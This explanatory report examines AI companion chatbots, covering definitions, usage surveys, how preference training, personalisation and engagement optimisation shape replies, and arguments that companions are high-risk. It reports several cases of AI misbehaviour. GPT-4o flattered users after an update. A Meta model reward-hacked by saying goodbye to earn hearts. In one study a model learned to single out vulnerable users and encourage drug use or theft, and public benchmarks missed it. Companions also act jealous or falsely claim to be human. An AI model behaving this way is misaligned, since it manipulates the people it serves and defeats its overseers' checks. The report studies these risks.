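# AI companion chatbots: the risks of combining personalisation with human-like conversation

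## What is an AI companion, and who uses one?

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or regularly used to provide an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. The best-known products are Replika, which gives each user one customisable friend or partner, and Character.AI, where users talk to characters that other users wrote. Many people also seek company from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which were built for writing, searching and other tasks.

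AI companions are chatbots that combine personalisation with human-like dialogue. Personalisation means that the chatbot adapts its replies to a single user, through memory of past chats, a profile or a chosen character. Human-like dialogue includes features of conversation with a person, such as humour, stated feelings and claims of lived experience. Researchers and child-safety groups have called this combination a high-risk use of AI, while some users say their companions have eased their loneliness. These views are hard to weigh against each other because there is no agreed definition of a companion. Published estimates of use range from 4% of people to more than 70%, depending on the definition.

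### Where the category begins and ends

Most written definitions of AI companions are based on their purpose. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes them as chatbots for "personalised, emotionally engaging interactions". *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts systems for sustained social and emotional interaction with systems that only answer questions or help with separate tasks. In *All too human?*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin prefers the term "Social AI" for conversational systems whose primary purpose is to meet social needs, usually over many conversations. His definition excludes therapy and tutoring chatbots, as well as ChatGPT, which OpenAI neither developed nor marketed as a friend.

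Shevlin has a further category, "indirect" Social AI, for cases where someone confides in an AI tutor, a therapy app such as Woebot, or ChatGPT, and comes to rely on it for company that its maker never advertised. He warns that rules aimed only at products sold as companions may miss such cases. Companion apps also overlap with therapy apps, since companies commonly market them, Replika included, as good for the user's mental health. But a therapy app aims at a result outside the conversation, usually an improvement in symptoms, while a companion app offers the conversation itself as the product.

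Shevlin's second reason for leaving ChatGPT out was that it could not retain enough of a long dialogue to sustain a relationship. That reason is weaker now because current systems, as Nguyen and colleagues describe them, draw on conversation histories and external memory for continuity. Companion apps still differ from assistants mostly in design emphasis and marketing, neither of which is a good guide to how a particular person uses them.

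On Character.AI, a user may be writing a story with a character as co-author, in which case a desperate or adoring line is part of the plot. Nguyen and colleagues set aside 41 of the 155 transcripts that Replika and Character.AI users had donated for research, about a quarter, because they consisted solely of storytelling and might not reflect the user's own state of mind. The lead researchers identified these transcripts by hand. But users can also speak as themselves to a fictional character, and a romance of that kind is a companion relationship by any of the definitions above.

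### From ELIZA to general assistants

The first program to draw this sort of response was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. It looked for patterns in what the user typed and returned a scripted reply, often the user's own statement turned into a question. Shevlin recounts that many students still found it easy to talk to, and that some told it quite personal things. Progress over the following decades was slow, and much of the interest was theoretical. For example, the Loebner Prize, which began in 1990, tested whether programs could pass for human in conversation.

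Replika, which the company Luka released in November 2017, brought the idea to a mass market. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has said it grew out of a chatbot she made from the text messages of a friend who died in 2015. Replika had 2 million users within about two months, 10 million by January 2023 and more than 40 million in 2025. These totals count everyone who has signed up, including people who have since stopped using it.

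Earlier AI companions mostly picked from scripts and stored replies, which made them repetitive but predictable. The current generation uses language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. By repeating that prediction, a model composes replies that nobody wrote in advance, on any subject the user raises and in any character's voice. Companies also train the models further towards replies that people like. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, built Character.AI on such models and opened it to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. By January 2024 it had 3.5 million visitors a day, the vast majority aged 16 to 30. The company barred under-18s from chatting with its characters in November 2025. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy, citing high costs and possible liabilities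 from litigation, and agreed to sell assets to Disney.

People also began using ChatGPT and its rivals for company. Someone who already has an assistant open for work can do this without downloading another app or deciding to get an AI friend.

### What a user sees

A new user of a companion app usually starts by choosing or creating a companion. Shevlin groups companions by who decides their personality. Replika users largely set it themselves. Other services offer ready-made characters, many of them from fiction, and some offer imitations of real people, living or dead. On Character.AI, the creator of a character writes a description and a greeting from the character's point of view, then refines it with sample conversations. Anyone who chats with the character can rate each reply from one to four stars.

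After that, the experience resembles texting. In the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the average user message was about 20 words long and the average reply was 38. Many services also let users speak, and the chatbot is available at any hour. Its replies can draw on earlier chats, so a user who mentions a job interview on Monday may get a question about it on Thursday.

Basic use is generally free. Replika has charged for closer relationships, offering the role of "friend" for free but limiting "partner", "spouse", "sibling" and "mentor" to its paid tiers. Character.AI charged for speed. Its subscription, which was $9.99 a month when it launched in 2023, gave users faster replies and let them skip the waiting room.

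People vary widely in how much they use a companion. The donated chat histories averaged 439 turns, but the median was 47, so a minority of users had very long relationships with a companion while many only tried one briefly. Surveys that ask whether a person has *ever* used a companion count both groups alike.

### Anthropomorphism, parasocial relationships and attachment

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Shevlin distinguishes an ironic form from a sincere one. A player who complains that a video-game character hates them is being ironic and would withdraw the remark if pressed. A user who is convinced that Replika returns their love is sincere, and Shevlin thinks this user is at greater risk of putting the chatbot ahead of human friends. He thinks many users lean towards sincerity, based on their own accounts, but acknowledges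 that attitudes lie on a continuum and that data are sparse. He also cites a survey by Colombatto and Fleming about ChatGPT, which is not marketed as a companion. Two-thirds of respondents agreed at least partly that it was conscious, though partial agreement is a low bar.

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a figure who does not know or care about the person who feels it. Scholars first used the term in the 1950s for audiences' feelings about radio and television performers. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) apply it to people and AI models in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The term fits chatbots imperfectly because a television presenter never answers the viewer, while a chatbot answers every message and may use the person's name. The relationship therefore looks like an exchange, even if only one party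 feels anything.

Attachment is a user's emotional bond with an AI. One measure of it, used by Kirk and colleagues, is separation distress, the sadness a person reports when conversations with the AI end. Nguyen and colleagues argue that affection or intimacy towards an AI can be meaningful without harming a person's wellbeing or independence. They reserve the term "emotional overreliance" for reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that erodes the user's autonomy. The number of attached users therefore does not show how many have been harmed.

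### How many people use them

The lowest of the prominent estimates comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey. The highest comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of American teenagers for the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media. Three other estimates fall between them. They come from the British sample of Kirk and colleagues, an American poll described in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), and a Gallup study of young people covered by the news site 404 Media in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026).

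| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever using a chatbot "for companionship" | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | The same adults | Ever using a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Elon University | US adults who use the internet, 2026 | Significant emotional or social interactions with models such as ChatGPT | 27% |
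| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Using AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Gault, on Gallup's study | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Having used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Having ever used an AI companion, on a broad definition | 72% |

Age explains part of the spread. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that the youngest adults turn to chatbots for emotional support at about twice the rate of adults as a whole. That difference is too small to explain the gap between 4% and 72%, most of which comes from how the survey questions were worded.

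Robb and Mann gave the teenagers they surveyed a definition of AI companions before asking any questions. It described "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and gave as examples chatting about one's day, getting a different perspective on a problem and role-playing with characters from a favourite show. It named Character.AI and Replika, and included ChatGPT and Claude if the teenager used them as companions. A single use was enough to count towards the 72%. Fewer teenagers were regular users, with 52% using a companion at least a few times a month and 13% daily. Only 9% described theirs as a friend or best friend and 8% used one for romantic or flirtatious interactions, while 46% regarded it as a tool or program. The 72% may be somewhat high. Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some teenagers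 had confused companions with models like ChatGPT in general, despite the definition.

Reports that repeated the figure left out much of this detail. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) states that 72% of teenagers "use AI for companionship", which is a much stronger claim than saying they have tried something that fits the definition at least once. Users most often gave curiosity and entertainment as their reasons.

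Pew's 4%, by contrast, is probably too low. Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users whether they ever used one "for companionship", without giving examples, and a person who tells ChatGPT about a bad day most evenings might well answer no. Saying yes is somewhat embarrassing, and people may never have thought of their habit as companionship. About half of American adults use chatbots, so the 4% amounts to 8% of chatbot users.

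Estimates are closer when researchers ask about the same activity. Robb and Mann found that 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a separate US survey in which 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The figure rises again when the wording is softer. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), pollsters dropped the word "companion" and asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 whether they had used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems. Of those who used AI, 37% had, or roughly a third of all the children surveyed.

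The British data best distinguish the use of companion products from the use of any AI for company. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, a third had turned to AI for company or support in the past year, with 8% of the whole sample doing so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used a product designed for companionship, while 68% had used a general-purpose assistant. These two percentages are probably shares of the third who had sought company or support from AI, since 68% is more than the share of the whole sample who had done so. If so, fewer than 2% of British adults had used a dedicated companion app. The participants matched the census on demographic characteristics, but they had signed up for a month-long trial of conversations with AI, so they may have been more open to chatbots than other British adults.

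Elon University also counted people who use general assistants, including those who confide in them, seek advice on important life issues or would be unhappy to lose them. About a third of this group, or roughly 9% of American adults online, considered the AI a friend. The young people Gallup surveyed were also far more likely to have asked AI for advice (68%) than to have used it as a companion. Gault reports that nearly half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and that a middling rating was the most common in most countries. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier on average, though Gallup's researchers could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI friendship came first.

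Company records give a much smaller number again, because they count messages, whereas surveys count people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. That is compatible with a third of adults having sought company or support from AI, because someone who sends fifty messages about spreadsheets and one about a divorce is included in the survey total even though only about 2% of their messages are personal.

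## How are companions made to please one user and sound like a person?

Someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce and someone with a partner on Replika are both talking to a language model that a company has trained to give replies people like. People often treat three ways of shaping these replies as one. Preference training uses the choices of many raters to make a model give the replies that people in general prefer. Personalisation adapts the replies to one user. Engagement optimisation favours replies that keep users talking or bring them back another day. A company can do any one of these without the others. Preference training alone can make a model affectionate and agreeable, even if the model has no information about the user and its developer never tried to lengthen a conversation.

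### Training on the choices of many raters

A language model trained only to predict text can continue a conversation in the style of almost anyone who has written online. Developers narrow this range of styles by training it on examples of good replies, which come from people or existing models (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). They then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's choices between replies into a score and trains the model to write replies that score higher.

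RLHF starts with comparisons. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a rater, often a paid worker following written guidelines, picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer uses them to train a reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model altered to produce a single number for each reply. The Bradley–Terry formula gives these numbers their meaning. It links the scores of two replies, r(A) and r(B), to the chance that a rater prefers A:

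P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chances depend only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives A about 73%. Training raises the scores of chosen replies and lowers those of rejected ones to fit the formula to the raters' choices as closely as possible.

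The developer then trains the chatbot itself. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model pushed only towards a high score can end up producing odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its original version. The weight of this penalty, written β, sets how much drift they tolerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution to the trade-off, in which the new probability of each reply is proportional to:

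original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose raters choose a warmer, more agreeable reply over a blunter one 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1 (an illustrative value), training multiplies the odds of the warmer reply by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. This raises its probability from 50% to about 98%.

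Raters preferred the warmer reply by only 60 to 40, but the trained model gives it almost every time. With β at 1, the model would have matched that split, so the exaggeration comes from the weak penalty. Even if the original model had given the warmer reply only one time in ten, training would still have raised it above 85%. Real training stops short of this ideal solution, and the reward model only estimates what raters like, but the model still shifts in the same direction.

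In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this mechanism produces sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that training increases a behaviour exactly when the original model's replies that show it earn more reward, suitably weighted, than its other replies. The proof covers any measurable trait of a reply, including warmth and flirtation.

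To see how often the condition holds, they took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies averaged a higher score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring reply from larger sets of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

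Preference training therefore does not have to produce flattery, and on most of these questions it pushed towards the truth. But the questions had checkable answers. A companion's user is more likely to say that a friend has treated them badly. A rater cannot check this and may favour the reply that feels supportive. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply, because people then reward agreement with their own mistakes. Apps that ask users to rate replies collect this kind of judgement.

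*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut that many developers now use. It trains the chatbot on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, without building a separate reward model. The trade-off between matching the preferred replies and staying close to the original model remains the same.

### Adapting to one user

In the example above, the four in ten raters who preferred the blunter reply would almost never get it. Personalisation is one way to address this. Most methods work through the system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the conversation begins. On Chai, a companion app with millions of users, every character is the same underlying chatbot with a character prompt that tells it to respond as a particular person in a particular situation. Choosing a character is therefore a form of personalisation, even before the chatbot has learned anything about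 the user.

Stored memory works in a similar way. For their four-week British trial, Kirk and colleagues had one of OpenAI's models summarise each conversation, then added the summaries to the system prompt for later conversations. The summaries covered facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the advice the chatbot had given and anything it had claimed about its own identity. Later sessions used the same chatbot with a longer prompt.

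A user profile can supply the same sort of information without any past conversation. For the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about their personality, life events and hobbies, which took a median of 26 minutes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the answers into a plain-language description, so that a score of 4 out of 5 on one scale became "often stays on task". Commercial assistants have similar features, such as the "custom instructions" that ChatGPT users can write about themselves.

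Personalised fine-tuning trains the model on the individual's choices. In one method, each user has ten learned vectors, lists of numbers that the system places ahead of the user's message. Training adjusts the vectors and the model together to fit the replies the user preferred. Each user's vectors are a different mixture of the same components, so the system can use what it has learned from other people when someone has given few ratings. A new user gets a generic set. A user could not read and correct these vectors as they could a written profile.

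### PRISM-X: testing personalisation on the people it was for

Researchers have mostly tested such methods on simulated users, which are language models imitating people. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on real people. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from 21 language models for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, tried models trained on those ratings.

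Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. They held four sets of conversations: one on anything they liked, one on their values, one on a controversial subject and one on their emotional wellbeing. They chose the best of four opening replies, then chatted with all the models for at least two minutes. Afterwards, they rated the models out of 100 and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription.

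| Model | How the researchers made it | Share of first choices | Rating, compared with the base model | Weekly price, compared with the base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Meta's Llama 3.1, unchanged | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | Llama with the user's demographics, or a fuller profile, in the system prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | Llama trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
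| Personalised fine-tuning | The same ratings, with vectors for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |

Most of the gain came from training on what people in general liked. Adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points out of 100. The advantage of fine-tuning also held in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the original ratings had not specifically covered.

Personalisation may have a larger effect in companions than it did in this study. The original dataset held about 46 ratings per person, all two years old, whereas someone who talks to a companion every evening supplies far more evidence of what they currently like. The prompted model also did poorly partly because its replies were shorter. Its opening replies averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the base model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that participants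 would choose a reply by 1.57. Once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, the prompted model no longer did significantly worse than the base model in participants' choices and rankings. The personalised model still led the base model on all the main measures, while the pooled model's lead shrank considerably.

Fine-tuning changed the style and content of the replies as well as their length. The researchers had GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, grade the replies on several traits from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other models on sycophancy, 0.46 points higher on specificity (how concrete and tailored the content was) and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which means acting as a social peer, claiming shared experiences and encouraging an emotional connection. With length held constant, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each additional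 point of specificity, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

People therefore valued useful content most, which suggests they want more than flattery. But training on ordinary ratings was enough to move these models towards flattering and befriending users, even though nobody had instructed them to. The ratings covered brief conversations, so raters had little chance to notice any long-term harm.

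Participants also had trouble telling whether a model knew anything about them. In 79% of trials, the opening reply they liked best was also the one they thought most personalised. The pooled model seemed more personal to them than the prompted model, even though only the prompted model had information about the user. A company could make a companion feel attentive to its user simply by having it give replies that most people like.

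### Training for engagement

Engagement optimisation uses what users do after a reply, whereas preference training uses judgements of which reply is better. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early public account from Chai, whose researchers wanted to make a companion that people would keep coming back to. They used GPT-J, a small model by current standards, which they had trained on novels and other literature because standard dialogue data made its replies bland.

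The researchers automatically labelled past replies as engaging or not. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send more messages; in another, if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply. They trained a reward model to predict these labels, then had the chatbot draft four replies to each message and sent the user the one with the highest score. This method selects among replies without changing the chatbot's own weights, but it still steers the conversation towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

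The researchers tested the reward models on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and counted how many were still active on day 30. Selecting for continued conversation raised this retention rate by 12% relative to a chatbot without a reward model. Selecting for replies that users did not ask to replace raised it by 25%, and combining the two raised it by 30%. Selecting for continuation alone lengthened conversations the most (by 24%) but raised retention the least, so the number of messages in a chat is a poor guide to whether a user will return.

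The paper is rough, with an "X" in place of some numbers, and the models are long out of date. It is still useful as history because the company tested the method on the most direct measures of users' attention and published the results. The researchers did not measure whether users who stayed were better off.

Meta has tried a signal that falls between preference and engagement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to earn the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Hearts were chosen partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot 8 to 14 days later. Developers balanced the heart signal against separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, up from about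 one per thousand messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model's tone also became more "bubbly", and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

That version also began saying goodbye too often. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, sometimes when the user had shown no wish to end the conversation. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to say goodbye. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend. The effect of such training depends heavily on which user behaviour a company counts. Training on hearts pushed the chatbot to end conversations, whereas Chai's continuation signal favoured prolonging them.

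More worryingly, a model may learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy-style chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and some gave a thumbs up if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to do so. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this behaviour, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else.

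Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed this behaviour, showing no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% of such users. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to remove it, even when they made up three quarters of the total.

A serious limitation of the experiment is that no real person took part. In PRISM-X, a simulated user that saw a participant's actual conversations picked that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, whereas participants' own ratings agreed with their top ranking 69% of the time. The vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' main experiment also came with background text suggesting that they were gullible or dependent. This was an unusually plain cue, although the researchers found similar results when they did not state these traits. Williams and colleagues argue that if a small minority of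 real users reward harmful encouragement, and something in their messages identifies them, training can teach a model to identify them. The long, intimate chat histories in a companion app would contain many such clues.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in a public release. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

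In its later account, OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish how much each change contributed.

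Before launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal that training has made it sycophantic.

### The cues that make a chatbot sound human

In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues divide relationship-seeking behaviour into human-like dialogue, including humour and stated feelings, and behaviour that builds a bond. For example, the chatbot builds a bond by disclosing more about itself over time and showing that it is invested in the user. Companion apps add cues outside the text, including a name, a picture or a voice. Training and product design both contribute to most of these features.

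| Cue | What training contributes | What product design contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm, enthusiastic tone | Raters and users reward it | A system prompt or a "friendly" setting can strengthen it |
| Humour and personality | The model learns both from human writing | A character description fixes a particular style |
| Stated feelings and lived experience | Human writing is full of first-person accounts | A character can come with an invented past |
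| Growing self-disclosure | The model learns how people confide in each other | Memory keeps its claims consistent from one chat to the next |
| Interest in the user | Training can make follow-up questions more or less common | Memory supplies things to ask about |
| Name, picture, voice or a role such as "partner" | Little or nothing | The company or the user chooses them |

A cue that comes from a prompt can be easier to remove than one built into the model. Kirk and colleagues compared models instructed to be friendly or distant with a model whose internal workings they had altered directly with a steering vector. They then simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation. The instructed models' scores shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the altered model's shifted by less than a quarter of a point. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o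 was similar. Editing the system prompt reduced the problem quickly, but the company still had to bring back the older model.

Friendliness and sycophancy also seem to be linked inside the model. As the researchers turned the steering vector from its most distant setting to its warmest, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%, although they had trained the vector on examples of relationship-seeking and weren't trying to make the model more agreeable. A developer who wants a warm companion may have to work separately on making it willing to disagree with its user.

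General-purpose assistants have been moving in the same direction as companion apps. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, by both large developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and smaller ones. GPT-4.1 graded one reply to each prompt for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points with each later year of release (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

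That is a fast rise, but it was measured in single replies, which cannot show whether a chatbot discloses more about itself over several weeks, and the grader was a language model. The sample also ends in 2025, before the current generation of assistants. The cause of the rise is uncertain. PRISM-X shows that training on people's ratings can make a model more relationship-seeking without anyone intending it, but companies have also deliberately offered warmer personalities for users to choose from, and either or both could explain the trend.

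## Why have companions been called a high-risk use of AI?

People call companions "high-risk" in three different senses. Researchers use the term to predict that companions are likely to cause harm because of how they work. Child-safety groups use it, or a stronger term, as a rating for products they have tested. In European Union law, it is a legal class, and companies whose products fall into it have extra duties. A product can get a very bad rating without belonging to the legal class, and most companions available in Europe seem to be in that position.

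### The argument from how companions work

Researchers have built up the prediction over several papers. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People form bonds with things that respond as a person would.
2. Personalisation makes the responses fit the user better, which strengthens the bond.
3. The bond makes the user less sceptical of what the chatbot tells them and more willing to disclose private things.
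4. The company gains when the user keeps coming back.

Together, these steps would give a company a reason to deepen a user's bond with the companion and the means to do it, whether or not that is good for the user. Nobody has to intend harm, since training for engagement could deepen the bond on its own.

In an early taxonomy of language-model harms, Weidinger and colleagues warned that people who anthropomorphise a chatbot may rely on it too much or use it unsafely, and that others could exploit their trust to obtain private information. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) drew on that taxonomy in *Personalisation within bounds* and asked what would change if a model adapted to each user.

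They found that many of the risks came with the benefits. A model that predicts what someone wants is more useful but may be more addictive. One that seems to understand its user is better company, but the user may become unhealthily attached to it or reveal sensitive information. Over-reliance can come from a system that works "too well", but safety testing usually looks for replies that go wrong.

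One example from Kirk and colleagues is a chatbot that told a person it had been in love only once and that distance had ended the relationship. They call this dishonest anthropomorphism because it falsely signals that the system is human.

Personalised models had not yet reached products such as ChatGPT at scale when they wrote, so they relied heavily on analogies with social media and recommender systems. They still stated in a footnote that the risks of using personalised models for emotional support outweigh the benefits. They cited anthropomorphism, privacy and the chance that poorer people would get a chatbot while richer people saw a human professional. This was a judgement, made without measurements of harm or benefit.

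Lists of AI risks now routinely include this worry. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled from earlier classifications, places emotional dependence and withdrawal from human relationships under "Overreliance and unsafe use". Because later lists draw on earlier ones, their agreement is weak evidence that the harm is likely.

### From design choices to harm

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) tried to map how each harm might come about. Their map is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows never loop back. The arrows run from eight common causes, such as commercial incentives and training for engagement, to a trait of the companion, and from that trait to harms such as reduced autonomy, poorer human relationships or death. They analyse four traits in detail and discuss fourteen others briefly.

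One of the four is "high attachment anxiety", where a companion acts needy or jealous. Training for engagement might reward clinging, and the model has probably learned from a lot of jealous dialogue in fiction and online. Some users also choose such characters, such as "possessive boyfriend" on Character.AI. A user might see less of their friends to avoid upsetting the companion, and become isolated. Knox and colleagues contrast this with a companion that tells the user to enjoy an evening out.

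Chatbots can clearly act jealous. In 2023 an early version of the Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that he was not happily married and that it was in love with him, and a Replika user has described a companion that preferred him not to date anyone else. It is much less certain that this jealousy leads users to lose friends. For that claim, Knox and colleagues rely on individual cases, including that of a Florida teenager who became isolated during an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide.

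Their standard for harm is broad. A companion harms someone who would have been better off with no companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A companion could therefore leave a lonely person better off than before and still count as harmful, if its jealous behaviour did damage that a better design would have avoided. This standard is sensible for a designer, who can choose between designs, but less useful to a government deciding whether to allow companions at all, because it needs to know how people would fare without them.

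Knox and colleagues acknowledge that much of the map is speculation. They included any trait they found plausibly harmful, and drew on science fiction as well as real incidents. They describe every arrow as a hypothesis that researchers could test, for example in a randomised trial.

### Which steps have evidence behind them?

The best-supported step in the argument is that people bond with responsive machines. People confided even in ELIZA, a very simple program. In an experiment that Knox and colleagues cite, participants were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it fearfully objected to being turned off, and many gave compassion as a reason.

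The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 582 posts about mental health in a Replika forum. Some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs, occasionally ahead of their own. Because the analysis covered only people who chose to post, it shows that such bonds occur but not how common they are.

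The evidence that personalisation strengthens the bond is weaker. Freire and colleagues cite research in which users who found a companion more personalised, or more human-like, were also more attached to it. But attachment might make a chatbot seem more personalised, and the participants in PRISM-X were poor judges of whether a model knew anything about them.

There is some evidence that a bond with a chatbot raises disclosure, but the evidence that it lowers scepticism is mixed. Kirk and colleagues' 2023 taxonomy cites a study in which personalisation made people more willing to give personal information to a digital assistant, though the study measured only their intentions. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming of who takes ChatGPT's advice. People who credited it with knowledge and reasoning were more likely to accept the advice, but those who credited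 it with feelings were slightly less likely to. A chatbot that seems emotional therefore does not automatically gain authority, at least in a brief exchange. The study did not follow people who had confided in a companion for months, and their trust may work differently.

Chai showed that training for engagement can raise retention substantially. However, this incentive for companies does not determine how they behave. Freire and colleagues note that an audit of companion apps found manipulative farewell messages in some apps but none in one called Flourish. Use does not guarantee profit either, as Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests.

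Even if every step is right, the claim that they together cause widespread harm is still a hypothesis. Heavy companion users report lower wellbeing on average, but Freire and colleagues point out that people who are already isolated may be more likely to seek out a companion.

### The "unacceptable" rating for under-18s

Product tests avoid some of this uncertainty because testers can see directly what a companion does. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) announced the results of tests on Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions, which the group ran with Stanford medical school's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation.

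The testers easily bypassed age checks and the extra protections that Character.AI had added for teenagers. They got the companions to engage in sexual role-play, produce racial stereotypes and give dangerous advice, including suggestions that users harm themselves or others. Companions also routinely claimed to be real and to have feelings, despite disclaimers.

Common Sense Media assessed social AI companions against its own principles, which cover safety, fairness, trustworthiness and the potential for human connection. It rated the companions "Unacceptable" for minors and recommended that nobody under 18 use them. It also wanted companies to use stronger age checks than asking users how old they are.

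The tests are persuasive evidence about safeguards, because if testers can get past an age check with little effort, a determined 15-year-old probably can too. They are less informative about what usually happens when a teenager chats with a companion, since the announcement gives no failure rates. The announcement also lists worsening mental health conditions and compulsive attachment among the findings, but a product test cannot measure these effects on real teenagers.

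The missing failure rates matter less for a rating than for a prediction, because a parent may reasonably refuse an app that gives a child dangerous advice even once in a thousand conversations. But the rating does not cover adults, and it describes the products as they were in April 2025, about seven months before Character.AI banned chats for under-18s. Common Sense Media was also supporting bills on companions in California and New York, so it was not neutral.

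### A more cautious scientific assessment

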